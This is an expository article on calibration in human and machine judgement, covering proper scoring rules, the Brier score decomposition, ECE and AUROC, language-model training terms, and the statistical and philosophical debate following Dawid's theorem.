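# Calibration in human and machine judgement: what it requires, how it is lost and how it is maintained

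## What calibration is and how it is scored

Calibration is the match between the probabilities a judge states and how often the judge is right. The judge can be a weather forecaster, a physician, a quiz contestant or a computer program that sorts photographs. If a judge is calibrated, about 80% of the claims it gives an 80% probability are true, as are about 60% of those it gives 60%. A judge is overconfident if its claims come true less often than it states, and underconfident if they come true more often.

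Meteorologists worked out much of the mathematics, starting in 1950, because weather services had to grade forecasts such as "30% chance of rain". During the 1970s statisticians turned these methods into a general approach with uses in economics and psychology, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) recounts. Machine learning researchers took up the subject in large numbers only after 2017. In *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, Lane (2025) counts 82 major measures in their literature and estimates that about ten new ones have appeared each year since 2017. Most of the research on people and machines needs only a few of these measures.

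The paper that set off the recent interest concerned neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting a large number of numerical weights. In it, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P(answer is right | stated confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

The vertical bar means "given that". If a network makes 100 predictions, each with confidence 0.8, 80 of them should be right. For a forecast of an event, "the event occurs" replaces "the answer is right".

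When a question has more than two possible answers, this definition covers only the answer the judge is most confident in. Lane describes two stricter versions, one that checks the probability of each possible answer separately and one that requires the whole list of probabilities to be correct at once. For example, a diagnostic program might be right in 70% of the cases where it states "benign, 70%" and still misstate how the other 30% divides between a harmless infection and a tumour.

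Calibration is a property of a set of judgements, so no single case can show whether a judge is calibrated. A forecast of 70% is off by 0.3 if the event occurs and by 0.7 if it does not, but neither outcome shows that 70% was wrong. Ten forecasts of 70% are perfectly calibrated as a set if seven come true. Checking calibration therefore means grouping judgements made with similar confidence.

### The reliability diagram

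Analysts usually plot such a record as a reliability diagram, with stated probability on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis, both from 0 to 1. They sort the judgements into bins, often ten of equal width, so that all judgements between 0.7 and 0.8, for example, fall into one bin. For each bin, they plot one point showing the average stated probability and the share of claims that came true. A perfectly calibrated judge's points lie on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right.

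When a judge answers questions and states confidence in the answers, points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence and points above it indicate underconfidence. In forecasts of events, overconfidence can put points on both sides of the diagonal, because a forecaster can give probabilities that are too high for likely events and too low for unlikely ones. If events forecast at 90% occur 80% of the time, and events forecast at 10% occur 13% of the time, the right-hand point lies below the diagonal and the left-hand point above it. The line through them is flatter than the diagonal, which indicates overconfidence.

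Diagrams of real forecasts are rougher. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, drew several for 86 daily forecasts of rain at Niamey, Niger, between July and September 2016. One set of forecasts came from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs 52 versions of its weather simulation and uses the share that produce rain as the probability of rain. When 9 to 20 of the 52 runs produced rain (a stated probability of 17% to 38%), it rained on 12.5% of days. When 21 to 42 runs did (40% to 81%), it rained on 48% of days. These two groups appear in the diagram as flat steps, the lower one entirely below the diagonal and the upper one crossing it. The system could tell drier days from wetter ones, but within each step rain was not detectably more frequent when the stated probability was higher.

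Dimitriadis and colleagues found those steps with a procedure that merges neighbouring forecasts until the observed frequency never falls as the stated probability rises. They prefer it to fixed bins because going from nine bins to ten or eleven drastically changed the diagram for another set of forecasts at Niamey. A reliability diagram also doesn't show how many forecasts each point represents, so analysts often print a histogram underneath.

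### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, can rise while calibration gets worse. Guo and colleagues showed this with two networks that sort small photographs into 100 classes. A 5-layer network with a 1998 design had an average confidence close to its accuracy. A 110-layer network with a modern design was right more often, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. In one training run of such a network, the error on new photographs fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities were getting worse.

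A model can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to double-check. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that always states a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time.

That model lacks discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever numbers the judge uses. Discrimination can also exist without calibration. Suppose a judge states 99% confidence in every answer that turns out right and 95% in every answer that turns out wrong. Anyone who learned the pattern could tell the right answers from the wrong ones every time, yet the judge is wildly overconfident about the wrong ones, because none of the answers given 95% are right.

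Suppose two forecasters each give a probability for the same 100 events, of which 40 occur. Forecaster A states 40% every time. Forecaster B states 90% for 40 of the events, of which 32 occur, and 10% for the other 60, of which 8 occur. A is perfectly calibrated, because 40% of the events occurred. B is somewhat too extreme, because the 90% forecasts came true 80% of the time and the 10% forecasts came true 13.3% of the time. Yet almost anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella would prefer B's forecasts, because they separate likely events from unlikely ones. A sensible scoring method must therefore rate B above A, without giving either forecaster a reason to misstate what they believe.

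### Proper scoring rules

The incentive problem came first historically. Glenn Brier, of the US Weather Bureau, observed that forecasters under a grading system often found it easier to work out which forecast would score well than to work out the weather. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, called this "playing the system", and proposed a score that gives no opening for it. In its modern form the Brier score is

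Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

where N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability stated for event i, and yᵢ is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. Brier's own version added up the squared errors for "rain" and for "no rain", so his figures are twice as large. On his scale, ten real forecasts for a period in which it rained three times scored 0.19. Stating 30% on all ten occasions would have scored 0.42, and stating 20% would have scored 0.44.

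A short calculation shows why honesty is the best policy under this score. Let q be the probability that the judge really assigns to an event, and s the probability that it states. With chance q the event occurs and the penalty is (1 − s)²; with chance 1 − q it does not and the penalty is s². The expected score is

E(s) = q(1 − s)² + (1 − q)s².

Differentiating with respect to s gives

E′(s) = −2q(1 − s) + 2(1 − q)s = 2(s − q).

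This is zero only when s = q. The second derivative is 2, which is positive, so the point is a minimum, and a low score is a good one. Multiplying out the expected score gives an equivalent form that is worth keeping in mind:

E(s) = (s − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is the penalty for stating a probability that differs from the one the judge believes. The second is a penalty the judge cannot avoid, because the event itself is uncertain. A judge who believes 70% expects a total penalty of 0.21 for stating 70%, 0.25 for stating 90%, and 0.30 for stating 100%.

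A scoring rule is proper if judges can't improve their expected score by stating a probability other than the one they believe, and strictly proper if doing so always makes their expected score worse. Gneiting and Raftery (*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, 2005) trace the term to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy, and the idea at least as far back as I. J. Good in 1952.

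Rules that look just as reasonable can fail this test. If the penalty is the absolute difference instead of the squared difference, a 70% forecast receives a penalty of 0.3 if the event occurs and 0.7 if it does not. The expected penalty becomes q(1 − s) + (1 − q)s, which is a straight line in s. For any q above one half, the line slopes downward, so the expected penalty is lowest at s = 1. The rule therefore rewards exaggeration, since a judge who believes the probability is 70% expects a penalty of 0.42 for stating it honestly and 0.30 for claiming certainty.

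Scoring by accuracy alone has a milder defect. A rule that counts only whether the stated probability fell on the correct side of one half is proper but not strictly proper, as Dimitriadis and colleagues note. A judge who believes 70% gets the same score by stating 51%, 70% or 99%. Most examinations and most tests of AI systems use this kind of scoring.

The other strictly proper rule in wide use is the logarithmic score, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to what actually happened:

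Logarithmic score = −(1/N) × Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)].

The expected logarithmic score has the derivative (s − q)/(s(1 − s)), which is again zero only at s = q. The denominator shrinks towards zero as s approaches 0 or 1, so the logarithmic score penalises extreme misstatements far more than the Brier score does. If an event fails to happen, a forecast of 90% receives a Brier penalty of 0.81 and a logarithmic penalty of 2.30. At 99% the penalties are 0.98 and 4.61, and at 100% they are 1 and infinity.

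The logarithmic score's severe penalty for confident errors is helpful in some uses and harmful in others. Lane argues in its favour that a good system should never assign zero probability to something that can happen, and against it that a single data point can dominate the result. Some data sets have errors in their answer keys, so one confident, correct prediction that is marked wrong can ruin an otherwise excellent score. Machine-learning engineers call the same quantity cross-entropy or negative log-likelihood, and commonly use it to train networks as well as to evaluate them.

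There are infinitely many proper rules, and they can be constructed geometrically from any curve over the interval from 0 to 1 that bends upward throughout. A judge who states the probability s receives a reward equal to the height at 1 of the curve's tangent at s if the event occurs, and the tangent's height at 0 if it does not. A judge who believes the probability is q therefore expects a reward equal to that tangent's height at q. The curve lies above each of its tangents except at the point of contact, so the highest tangent at q is the one that touches the curve there, and the judge does best by stating q. The curve −p(1 − p) yields the Brier score with its sign reversed, and the curve p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) yields the logarithmic score in the same way. McCarthy described the general pattern for finite sets of outcomes in 1956, and Gneiting and Raftery proved a version that covers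 forecasts of almost any quantity.

### Splitting the Brier score into its parts

A single score mixes together several things that one would like to know separately. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score is the sum of three terms:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a much shorter derivation than Murphy's by comparing three sets of forecasts for the same events. The first is the set the forecaster issued. The second, a corrected set, replaces each stated value with the frequency at which the event occurred when that value was given. The third, a reference set, gives the overall frequency, or base rate, every time. Reliability is the score of the issued forecasts minus the score of the corrected ones. Resolution is the score of the reference forecasts minus the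 score of the corrected ones. Uncertainty is the score of the reference forecasts.

The formulas follow from the expected-score calculation above. Suppose a forecaster uses the value pₖ on nₖ occasions out of N, and the event follows with frequency fₖ. The average penalty within that group is (pₖ − fₖ)² + fₖ(1 − fₖ), by the same algebra as before. Correcting the forecasts removes the squared part. With b for the base rate, the terms come out as

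Reliability = Σ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − fₖ)²

Resolution = Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − b)²

Uncertainty = b(1 − b).

Despite its name, the reliability term measures how unreliable the forecasts are. It is the average squared distance from the diagonal of the reliability diagram, so 0 is best. Resolution measures how much outcomes differ between the forecaster's groups, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the events, so it is the same for everyone who forecasts them.

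For Forecaster A there is a single group, with p = 0.4 and f = 0.4. Reliability is 0, resolution is 0 and uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the Brier score is 0.24. Forecaster B has two groups:

- Reliability = 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.6 × (0.1 − 0.133)² = 0.0047
- Resolution = 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.4)² + 0.6 × (0.133 − 0.4)² = 0.1067
- Uncertainty = 0.24

B's Brier score is 0.0047 − 0.1067 + 0.24 = 0.138. Miscalibration adds 0.0047 to the score, while sorting likely events from unlikely ones subtracts 0.1067, more than twenty times as much. B is much more accurate than the other forecaster despite being less well calibrated.

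B could easily improve further by stating 80% instead of 90% and 13.3% instead of 10%. That would reduce the reliability term to zero and the Brier score to 0.133. A can't improve this way, because A's forecasts are all the same number and a correction could only replace it with another single number. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert write that a statistical correction can in principle always repair reliability but cannot improve resolution.

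Brier scores from different sets of events are not directly comparable, because the uncertainty term depends on the base rate. In a desert where it rains on 5% of days, a forecaster who always states 5% has a Brier score of 0.0475, far better than B's 0.138, but has shown no skill. Meteorologists often allow for this by reporting the improvement over the base-rate forecast as a fraction of the largest possible improvement, which for B is (0.24 − 0.138)/0.24, or 42.5%. Gneiting and Raftery caution that such skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, although Murphy showed that for the Brier score, what a forecaster can gain by misstating probabilities becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows.

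*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the split from squared error to every strictly proper score. The split depends on the forecaster repeating values. People tend to do this because they like round numbers, but a computer program may never issue the same probability twice. Lane points out that every group then contains one event, so resolution equals uncertainty and the reliability term equals the entire score. Analysts of machine forecasts therefore have to group similar values first or fit a smooth correction.

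### Expected calibration error and AUROC

In machine learning the most familiar measure of calibration alone is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It uses the same bins as the reliability diagram and averages the vertical gaps between the points and the diagonal, with larger bins counting for more:

ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) × |fₖ − pₖ|

Here fₖ is the share of claims in bin k that were true, and pₖ is the average confidence in that bin. The formula gives 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.033 = 0.06 for Forecaster B and 0 for Forecaster A.

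ECE differs from the reliability term in Murphy's formula only in averaging absolute gaps instead of squared ones, and it has no term for resolution. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model can therefore push its ECE towards zero by stating its average accuracy every time, as Forecaster A does. This makes a low ECE weak evidence of quality on its own, even if the bins cause no statistical problems.

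For discrimination the common measure is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", a name left over from radar research. Its meaning is simpler than its name:

AUROC = P(a random right answer received more confidence than a random wrong one)

with ties counting as one half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence carries no information about correctness, and 1 means perfect separation. Only the order of the confidences matters, so a model that adds the same amount to all of them keeps its AUROC unchanged.

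Applying this measure to the two forecasters means treating each forecast as confidence in the claim "this event will occur". B's record has 40 × 60 = 2,400 pairs of one event that occurred and one that did not. B gave the event that occurred the higher probability in 1,664 pairs and gave both events the same probability in 672. Counting each tie as half, B scores (1,664 + 336)/2,400 = 0.83. Every pair in A's record is a tie, so A scores 0.5.

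| Measure | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability term (lower is better) | 0 | 0.0047 |
| Resolution term (higher is better) | 0 | 0.1067 |
| Uncertainty term | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.138 |
| Logarithmic score (lower is better) | 0.673 | 0.457 |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0.06 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.5 | 0.83 |

These figures treat the forecasts as probabilities of events. Research on quizzes and AI systems usually scores judges' confidence in their own answers instead. *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models* (2019) gives Murphy's decomposition for that case, with the judge's overall accuracy in place of the base rate.

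Suppose the two forecasters had to answer "yes" or "no" to each question and state their confidence. B's 10% forecasts become the answer "no" at 90%. B now states 90% on all 100 questions and is right on 84 of them, the 32 events that occurred after a "yes" and the 52 that did not occur after a "no". ECE is still 0.06 and the Brier score is still 0.138. But resolution has dropped to 0 and AUROC to 0.5, because B's confidence is the same on the 16 errors as on the correct answers. A, who answers "no" at 60% every time and is right on 60, also has an AUROC of 0.5. B's advantage in Brier score now comes entirely from the uncertainty term, which is 0.84 × 0.16 = 0.134 for B and still 0.24 for A. When the judge's own correctness is being scored, that term depends on the judge as well as the events, and it falls as the judge gets more answers right. A comparison of two AI systems by Brier score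 can therefore depend mostly on which one gets more answers right, and AUROC is a better measure of whether a system's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

### What a judge needs in order to be calibrated

Murphy's terms describe the numbers a judge states. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) generalises them to include what the judge knew beforehand. It splits the expected score into the loss from miscalibration, the loss from available information missing from the forecast, and the uncertainty that remains even with all the available information.

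Suppose forecaster B's notes divided the 60 unlikely events into 20 doubtful ones, of which 7 occurred, and 40 very unlikely ones, of which 1 occurred, but B stated 10% for all of them. Miscalibration accounts for 0.0047 of B's score, as before. Discarding the distinction accounts for another 0.0141, three times as much, and 0.1193 remains. Someone who sees only the stated probabilities can correct for the miscalibration, but would need B's notes to recover the distinction.

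It is therefore useful to keep apart what a judge has to go on from what it does with it. A working breakdown has four requirements:

- The judge needs an internal signal, in a brain or in a model, that differs between its right answers and its wrong ones.
- It needs a sound conversion of that signal into a stated probability.
- It needs feedback under which an accurate statement of confidence pays better than an inflated or a timid one.
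- It needs to work in conditions like those in which it learned.

Forecaster A shows that a judge who knows the base rate can be calibrated without any signal, but the signal makes calibration worth having. Errors in converting the signal into a probability appear in the reliability term and are often easy to repair. Proper scoring rules describe precisely what good feedback would be, though people and machines seldom receive it in that form.

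The last requirement is easy to overlook because it is an unstated assumption in the formulas. Guo and colleagues state that their methods for correcting a network's confidence assume that the data for training, fitting the correction and testing all come from the same source. If B's 90% forecasts come true 80% of the time in one season, relabelling them as 80% is the right correction for that season. If they come true only 60% of the time in the next season, the corrected forecasts are 20 points too high.

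### Terms for language models

Some of the evidence on calibration comes from language models, which are neural networks that continue a given text. They handle text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word. At each step, the model computes a next-token probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program running the model picks one token, usually by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step.

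The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, its probability is 0.68. Long answers get very small probabilities this way, so researchers often take the nth root, where n is the number of tokens. In this example, the cube root is 0.88. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that even for multiple-choice questions, the result depends on choices such as which tokens count as the answer.

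A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token of text. At each training step, its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. This penalty is the logarithmic score, which is a strictly proper scoring rule. However, it scores the model's predictions of text, and the most likely continuation of a sentence may well be a widespread misconception.

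Post-training turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make highly rewarded answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward reflects ratings from people or from a second model trained to imitate their preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check determines the reward, for example by comparing the answer with the known solution to a mathematics problem. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. The simplest form of RLVR gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. This scores accuracy alone, so any confidence the model states along the way has no effect on the reward.

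## What good calibration does and does not show about a judge

Much of what statisticians and philosophers have found since the early 1980s counts against treating a good calibration record as a sign that the judge knows the subject and reasons well about it.

### Dawid's theorem

The debate began in 1982, when the statistician A. P. Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that a coherent Bayesian who learns each outcome before making the next forecast must be certain that she will be calibrated in the long run. A Bayesian here is an ideal reasoner who gives a probability to everything she might observe and, as facts come in, replaces each probability with the conditional probability given those facts. She is coherent if her probabilities obey the laws of probability. If they don't, an opponent can offer her a set of bets, each fair by her own numbers, that together lose her money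 whatever happens.

The proof starts with a single day. Let Y be 1 if it rains tomorrow and 0 if not. Her forecast p is the average of Y under her own probabilities, given all she knows tonight, so under those probabilities the error Y − p averages zero. For example, if she forecasts 30%, she sees a 30% chance of an error of +0.7 and a 70% chance of an error of −0.3, so the average error is 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.

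We can select any set of days, such as those on which she forecasts about 30%, as long as we choose each day using only what she knows the night before. If we could use the outcome, we could pick only the dry days. On each selected day the expected error is still zero, whatever happened earlier. The running total of her errors on these days is therefore a martingale, like the winnings of a gambler who plays only fair games.

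Errors on different days are then uncorrelated, and each has a variance of p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. Over n picked days the average error has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n). That is 5 percentage points for 100 days and half a point for 10,000. To reach the infinite long run, Dawid divides the error on the nth picked day by n before adding up. The variance of this new total never exceeds

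(1/4)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = π²/24 ≈ 0.41,

and a martingale with bounded variance settles on a finite value with probability one. From this it follows that the plain average error shrinks to zero. If she forecasts about 30% infinitely often, she is certain that it will rain on about 30% of those days. She must be equally certain about her forecasts for Mondays, or for days that follow rain.

The proof uses only the forecaster's own probabilities and does not depend on the actual weather. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane described someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person is coherent, and is as certain of being calibrated as the best meteorologist is.

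### Is the certainty arrogant?

Dawid found the result disturbing. Suppose that each evening a forecaster states a temperature that she thinks the next day's maximum has a 50% chance of exceeding, and over several years the maximum exceeds it on 80% of days. Anyone else would tell her to raise her figures. But under her own probabilities, each day is like a new toss of a fair coin, whatever the record so far, because she already took that record into account when she chose the latest figure. If she raises the figure anyway, she abandons the probabilities she started with and becomes incoherent.

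This conflicts with Cromwell's rule, a principle Dawid found compelling, which is that nothing that could really happen should be given zero probability. Lasting miscalibration could plainly happen. Dawid wrote that the conflict had shaken his confidence in coherence as a universal standard. He advised forecasters to treat their own probabilities as a hospital would treat a diagnostic program, using them as long as they perform well and correcting or replacing them when their record turns bad. He admitted that nothing guarantees better forecasts afterwards.

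Kadane was less troubled by the paradox. A complete set of probabilities would already include a response to every possible run of weather, including the years in which 80% of days came out too warm, so a reasoner who had one would have no reason to revise it. But nobody has one, because composing it would mean anticipating all future data and every new meteorological theory. It seems better, then, to see a real forecaster who recalibrates as repairing an incomplete set of probabilities, which need not be incoherent. On this view, though, the theorem describes an ideal that no forecaster meets.

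The philosopher Gordon Belot (2013) took the charge of arrogance further in *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride). He considers a Bayesian who sees a sequence of 0s and 1s one digit at a time and must judge whether it is the binary expansion of a rational number. For every such reasoner, there is a rich infinite family of sequences on which her opinion never converges to the truth. If she is open-minded in a certain sense, those sequences are typical, yet she must assign zero probability to failing to converge. *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* extends the complaint to forecasters who are certain of their own calibration.

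"Typical" here means outside a negligible, or "meagre", set of sequences. Two players endlessly take turns extending a finite sequence, each by as many digits as they like, and a set is meagre if the second player can always keep the resulting infinite sequence outside it. The sequences on which a forecaster is calibrated form a meagre set, because the second player can always add enough outcomes that go against her forecasts to ruin her calibration again.

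Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues reply in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* that this standard is self-defeating. In a sequence that is typical in Belot's sense, the frequency of 1s swings forever between values near 0 and values near 1, so it has no limit. Anyone who gives typical sequences a high probability must therefore be nearly sure that the frequency of heads in repeated coin tosses has no limit, which is not a modest opinion. This is a serious defect in the measure of typicality, although it doesn't remove Dawid's original discomfort.

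Another reply, in *Bayesian Humility*, is that Belot's argument has no force against Bayesians who reject countable additivity, the rule that the probability of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities equals the sum of their separate probabilities. Without this rule, a reasoner may doubt that her opinions will converge to the truth. She has less room to doubt her calibration. The step from long finite runs to the infinite one needs the rule, but the bound of 1/(2√n) does not, so she must still be very confident of being nearly calibrated over any 10,000 picked days. Dawid also thought that his general conclusion would still hold without the rule.

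### An adversary no fixed method can satisfy

Dawid left open the possibility that some coherent set of probabilities could be adjusted to its past record so well that it would be calibrated whatever the weather did. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that no such set exists.

In the simplest version of the argument, an adversary controls the weather and makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Every day with a forecast of 30% is then wet, and every day with a forecast of 50% or 70% is dry. Each forecast misses by at least 50 percentage points, so the expected calibration error can never fall below 0.5. Oakes's own adversary sets only the probability of rain. That probability is x + ½ after a forecast x of up to 50% and 1 − x after a higher one, so it never equals the forecast. For example, the chance of rain is 80% after a forecast of 30%, and 30%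 after a forecast of 70%.

Knowing about the adversary doesn't help the forecaster, because whatever probability she states, she can infer from it that she should have stated another. Her own probabilities must therefore make this weather almost impossible. She gave each day's outcome a probability of at most one half, so she gave the first 20 outcomes together a probability of less than one in a million. She is certain that she will never meet the sequence that defeats her, even though it is possible.

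### Calibration by randomizing

If the forecaster follows a fixed method, the adversary can work out today's forecast before choosing today's weather, so it can always choose weather on which she does badly. It cannot work out the forecast in advance if she draws the number at random. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who randomizes can bring her stated probabilities as close to the observed frequencies as she likes, whatever the weather.

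Suppose a forecaster randomly picks either 49% or 51% as the chance of rain each day. The adversary may know this, but has to choose rain or sunshine before the random pick, so rainy days fall about equally on both forecasts. If half the days are wet, both forecasts are nearly right. If many more than half are wet, she soon sees this in her record and moves to higher forecasts.

Sergiu Hart's short proof that the forecaster can always succeed, in *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022), reverses the order of the problem by first supposing that she knows her adversary's strategy. Hart calls the adversary the rainmaker, and the strategy may involve chance. The forecaster would then announce each day's actual probability of rain, rounded to the nearest 10%, so she would forecast 70% on days when the true probability was between 65% and 75%. Over enough days, the observed frequency differs from the average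 probability by at most 5 points, so it lies between 60% and 80%, within 10 points of her forecast.

The forecaster does not know her opponent's strategy, but John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 applies to any finite game between two players who may randomize. It guarantees that a player with a good reply to each of her opponent's strategies also has a single randomized strategy that does equally well against all of them. In ordinary logic this step is a fallacy (every child has a mother, but no one is the mother of every child), and Hart stresses that it holds here only because the game is finite and the players may randomize. The forecaster makes the game finite by using a fixed list of N possible forecasts and a fixed number of days T. Rounding adds at most 1/(2N) to the average error and chance adds at most ½√(N/T), so with T = N³ the total is at most 1/N. A thousand days are therefore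 enough to guarantee an expected error of at most 10 percentage points, and a million days are enough for 1 point.

Several journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper on the ground that its result could not be true, and it was published seven years after the technical report. Hart's argument shows only that a suitable strategy exists, but others have constructed explicit ones.

These strategies require only the forecaster's past forecasts and their outcomes, so a long record of good calibration doesn't prove that she knows anything about the weather. The same is true of the forecaster in the previous section who states the base rate every day, though the randomizing forecaster achieves good calibration even if the base rate keeps changing. A bad record is more informative because it shows that the stated numbers can't be taken at face value. Outside a game against a hostile rainmaker, it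 usually also means that they can be corrected.

Foster and Hart (2022) conclude in *Calibeating* that one should test experts by their Brier score and not by their calibration. The Brier score also depends on how well a forecaster separates wet days from dry ones, which takes expertise. They then show that calibration can be gained without losing any of that expertise. In the simplest version, whenever the expert says 90%, an imitator announces the frequency of rain on the earlier days when the expert said 90%. In the long run, the imitator's Brier score is better than the expert's by the expert's full calibration error, though the imitator knows nothing that the expert doesn't. A minimax argument in the paper's appendix shows that an imitator who randomizes can achieve this and also be calibrated.

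### How fast calibration can be guaranteed

Researchers have since asked how small the error can be after T forecasts. They usually measure total error, which is the expected calibration error multiplied by T. Hart's figures correspond to a total of order T^(2/3), and for more than two decades nobody had a better guarantee. Dagan and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, first improved on this using a board game in which one player tries to preserve plus and minus signs and the other tries to erase them. Their proof lowers the exponent by an unspecified amount. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*, gave the first explicit exponent, about 0.6629.

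Dagan and colleagues also proved a lower bound by constructing an adversary that forces a total error of order T^0.54389 on any forecaster. For a million forecasts, ignoring constant factors, the old guarantee gives an average error of 1 percentage point, the new one 0.95 points and the adversary's minimum 0.18 points. The practical gain from this theoretical advance is therefore tiny so far. Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound*, turned the existence proof of the improved bound into an algorithm. The algorithm is efficient in the theoretical sense that its running time is a fixed power of T, but that power is 7/2, so a million forecasts would take something like 10²¹ steps.

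The best possible guarantee is known for a different measure, smooth calibration error, which lets errors at neighbouring forecast values offset each other. The usual measure treats 49.9% and 50.1% as unrelated forecasts, so a judge who says 50% every day can go from perfect to terrible calibration by adding a different minute amount each time. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) proves that the best guarantee for smooth calibration error is of order √T over T forecasts, an average of about 0.1 percentage points after a million. Ordinary coin tosses do not force an error of that size, because a forecaster can cancel past errors by shading later forecasts slightly. The proof therefore uses an adversary that penalises shading by raising the chance of rain after too many wet days and lowering it after too many dry ones.

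Oakes's result also matters much less under the smooth measure. Ji and Gu cite a 2025 method that uses no randomness and whose forecasts are never further than 2√T + 1, in total, from a perfectly calibrated set. Against the adversary with the 50% threshold, a forecaster could alternate between 49.9% and 50.1%. Half of her days would be wet, so moving each forecast by a tenth of a percentage point, to 50%, would make her record perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts would still be useless for deciding when to carry an umbrella.

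### Calibration or accuracy?

If calibration is so easy to achieve, it is hard to see why a reasoner should aim at it. In *Calibration: A Frequency Justification for Personal Probability* (1983), Bas van Fraassen used it instead to justify the laws of probability as rules for belief, without appealing to bets. On his view, opinions are vindicated when they match the frequencies of events, and a reasonable person holds only opinions that some possible course of events could vindicate. Someone who gives 60% to rain and 50% to no rain fails this test, because the frequencies of rain and no rain add up to 100% on any set of days. The opinions that pass are the coherent ones, meaning those that obey the laws of probability.

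The argument supports a requirement of coherence but nothing stronger. Kadane's believer in rain on odd-numbered days passes the test, because it might rain on exactly those days. Van Fraassen also needs a reason to think that matching frequencies makes an opinion good, and his critics attacked him on this point.

Teddy Seidenfeld, in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985), argued that calibration gives no guidance in the long run and rewards dishonesty in the short run. By Dawid's theorem, every coherent forecaster who gets feedback is certain of being calibrated in the long run, so expecting to be calibrated gives her no reason to prefer one coherent opinion to another. For the short run, suppose a forecaster is sure that one of two horses will win and thinks the favourite has a 90% chance. If she states 90% and 10%, her calibration error is 0.1 when the favourite wins and 0.9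 when it loses, for an expected error of 0.18. If she states 50% for each horse, exactly one of her two claims will come true, so her error is certain to be zero. The Brier score favours honesty instead, because her expected penalty is 0.09 if she states her real opinion and 0.25 if she states 50% for each.

Van Fraassen could answer that he never proposed to grade forecasters this way, because his argument requires only that calibration be possible. That is fair, but if a reasoner should give up actual calibration whenever it conflicts with using her evidence, it seems odd for him to insist that calibration be possible.

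In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998), James Joyce replaced calibration with accuracy, meaning closeness to the truth, as the aim for degrees of belief. A judge can do better on one and worse on the other, as in the previous section, where the less well calibrated of the two forecasters had a much better Brier score.

Joyce showed that accuracy can also give a reason to hold coherent opinions. In the earlier example of 60% for rain and 50% for no rain, the squared errors add up to 0.41 if it rains and 0.61 if it doesn't. With 55% and 45%, they add up to 0.405 and 0.605. The second pair is closer to the truth whether or not it rains, and for every incoherent set of opinions there is a coherent set with this advantage.

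Critics pointed out that the result depends on how one measures distance from the truth. With absolute instead of squared errors, both pairs score 0.9 if it rains and 1.1 if it doesn't, so the incoherent person gains nothing by changing. The best answer is that absolute error is a bad measure anyway, because it is not a proper score and rewards exaggeration. Mathematicians have since proved the result for all continuous strictly proper scores. Like van Fraassen's argument, accuracy doesn't determine which coherent opinions to adopt before the evidence comes in, but it does rank them afterwards, and Kadane's believer would do very badly.

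*The calibration question* (1984) raises another objection to calibration, that a match with frequencies in the infinite long run is irrelevant to judging the probability of any particular event. The paper instead treats calibration as a property of a person's whole body of opinion. On its definition, every coherent body of opinion is well calibrated, so calibration again gives no reason to prefer one to another.

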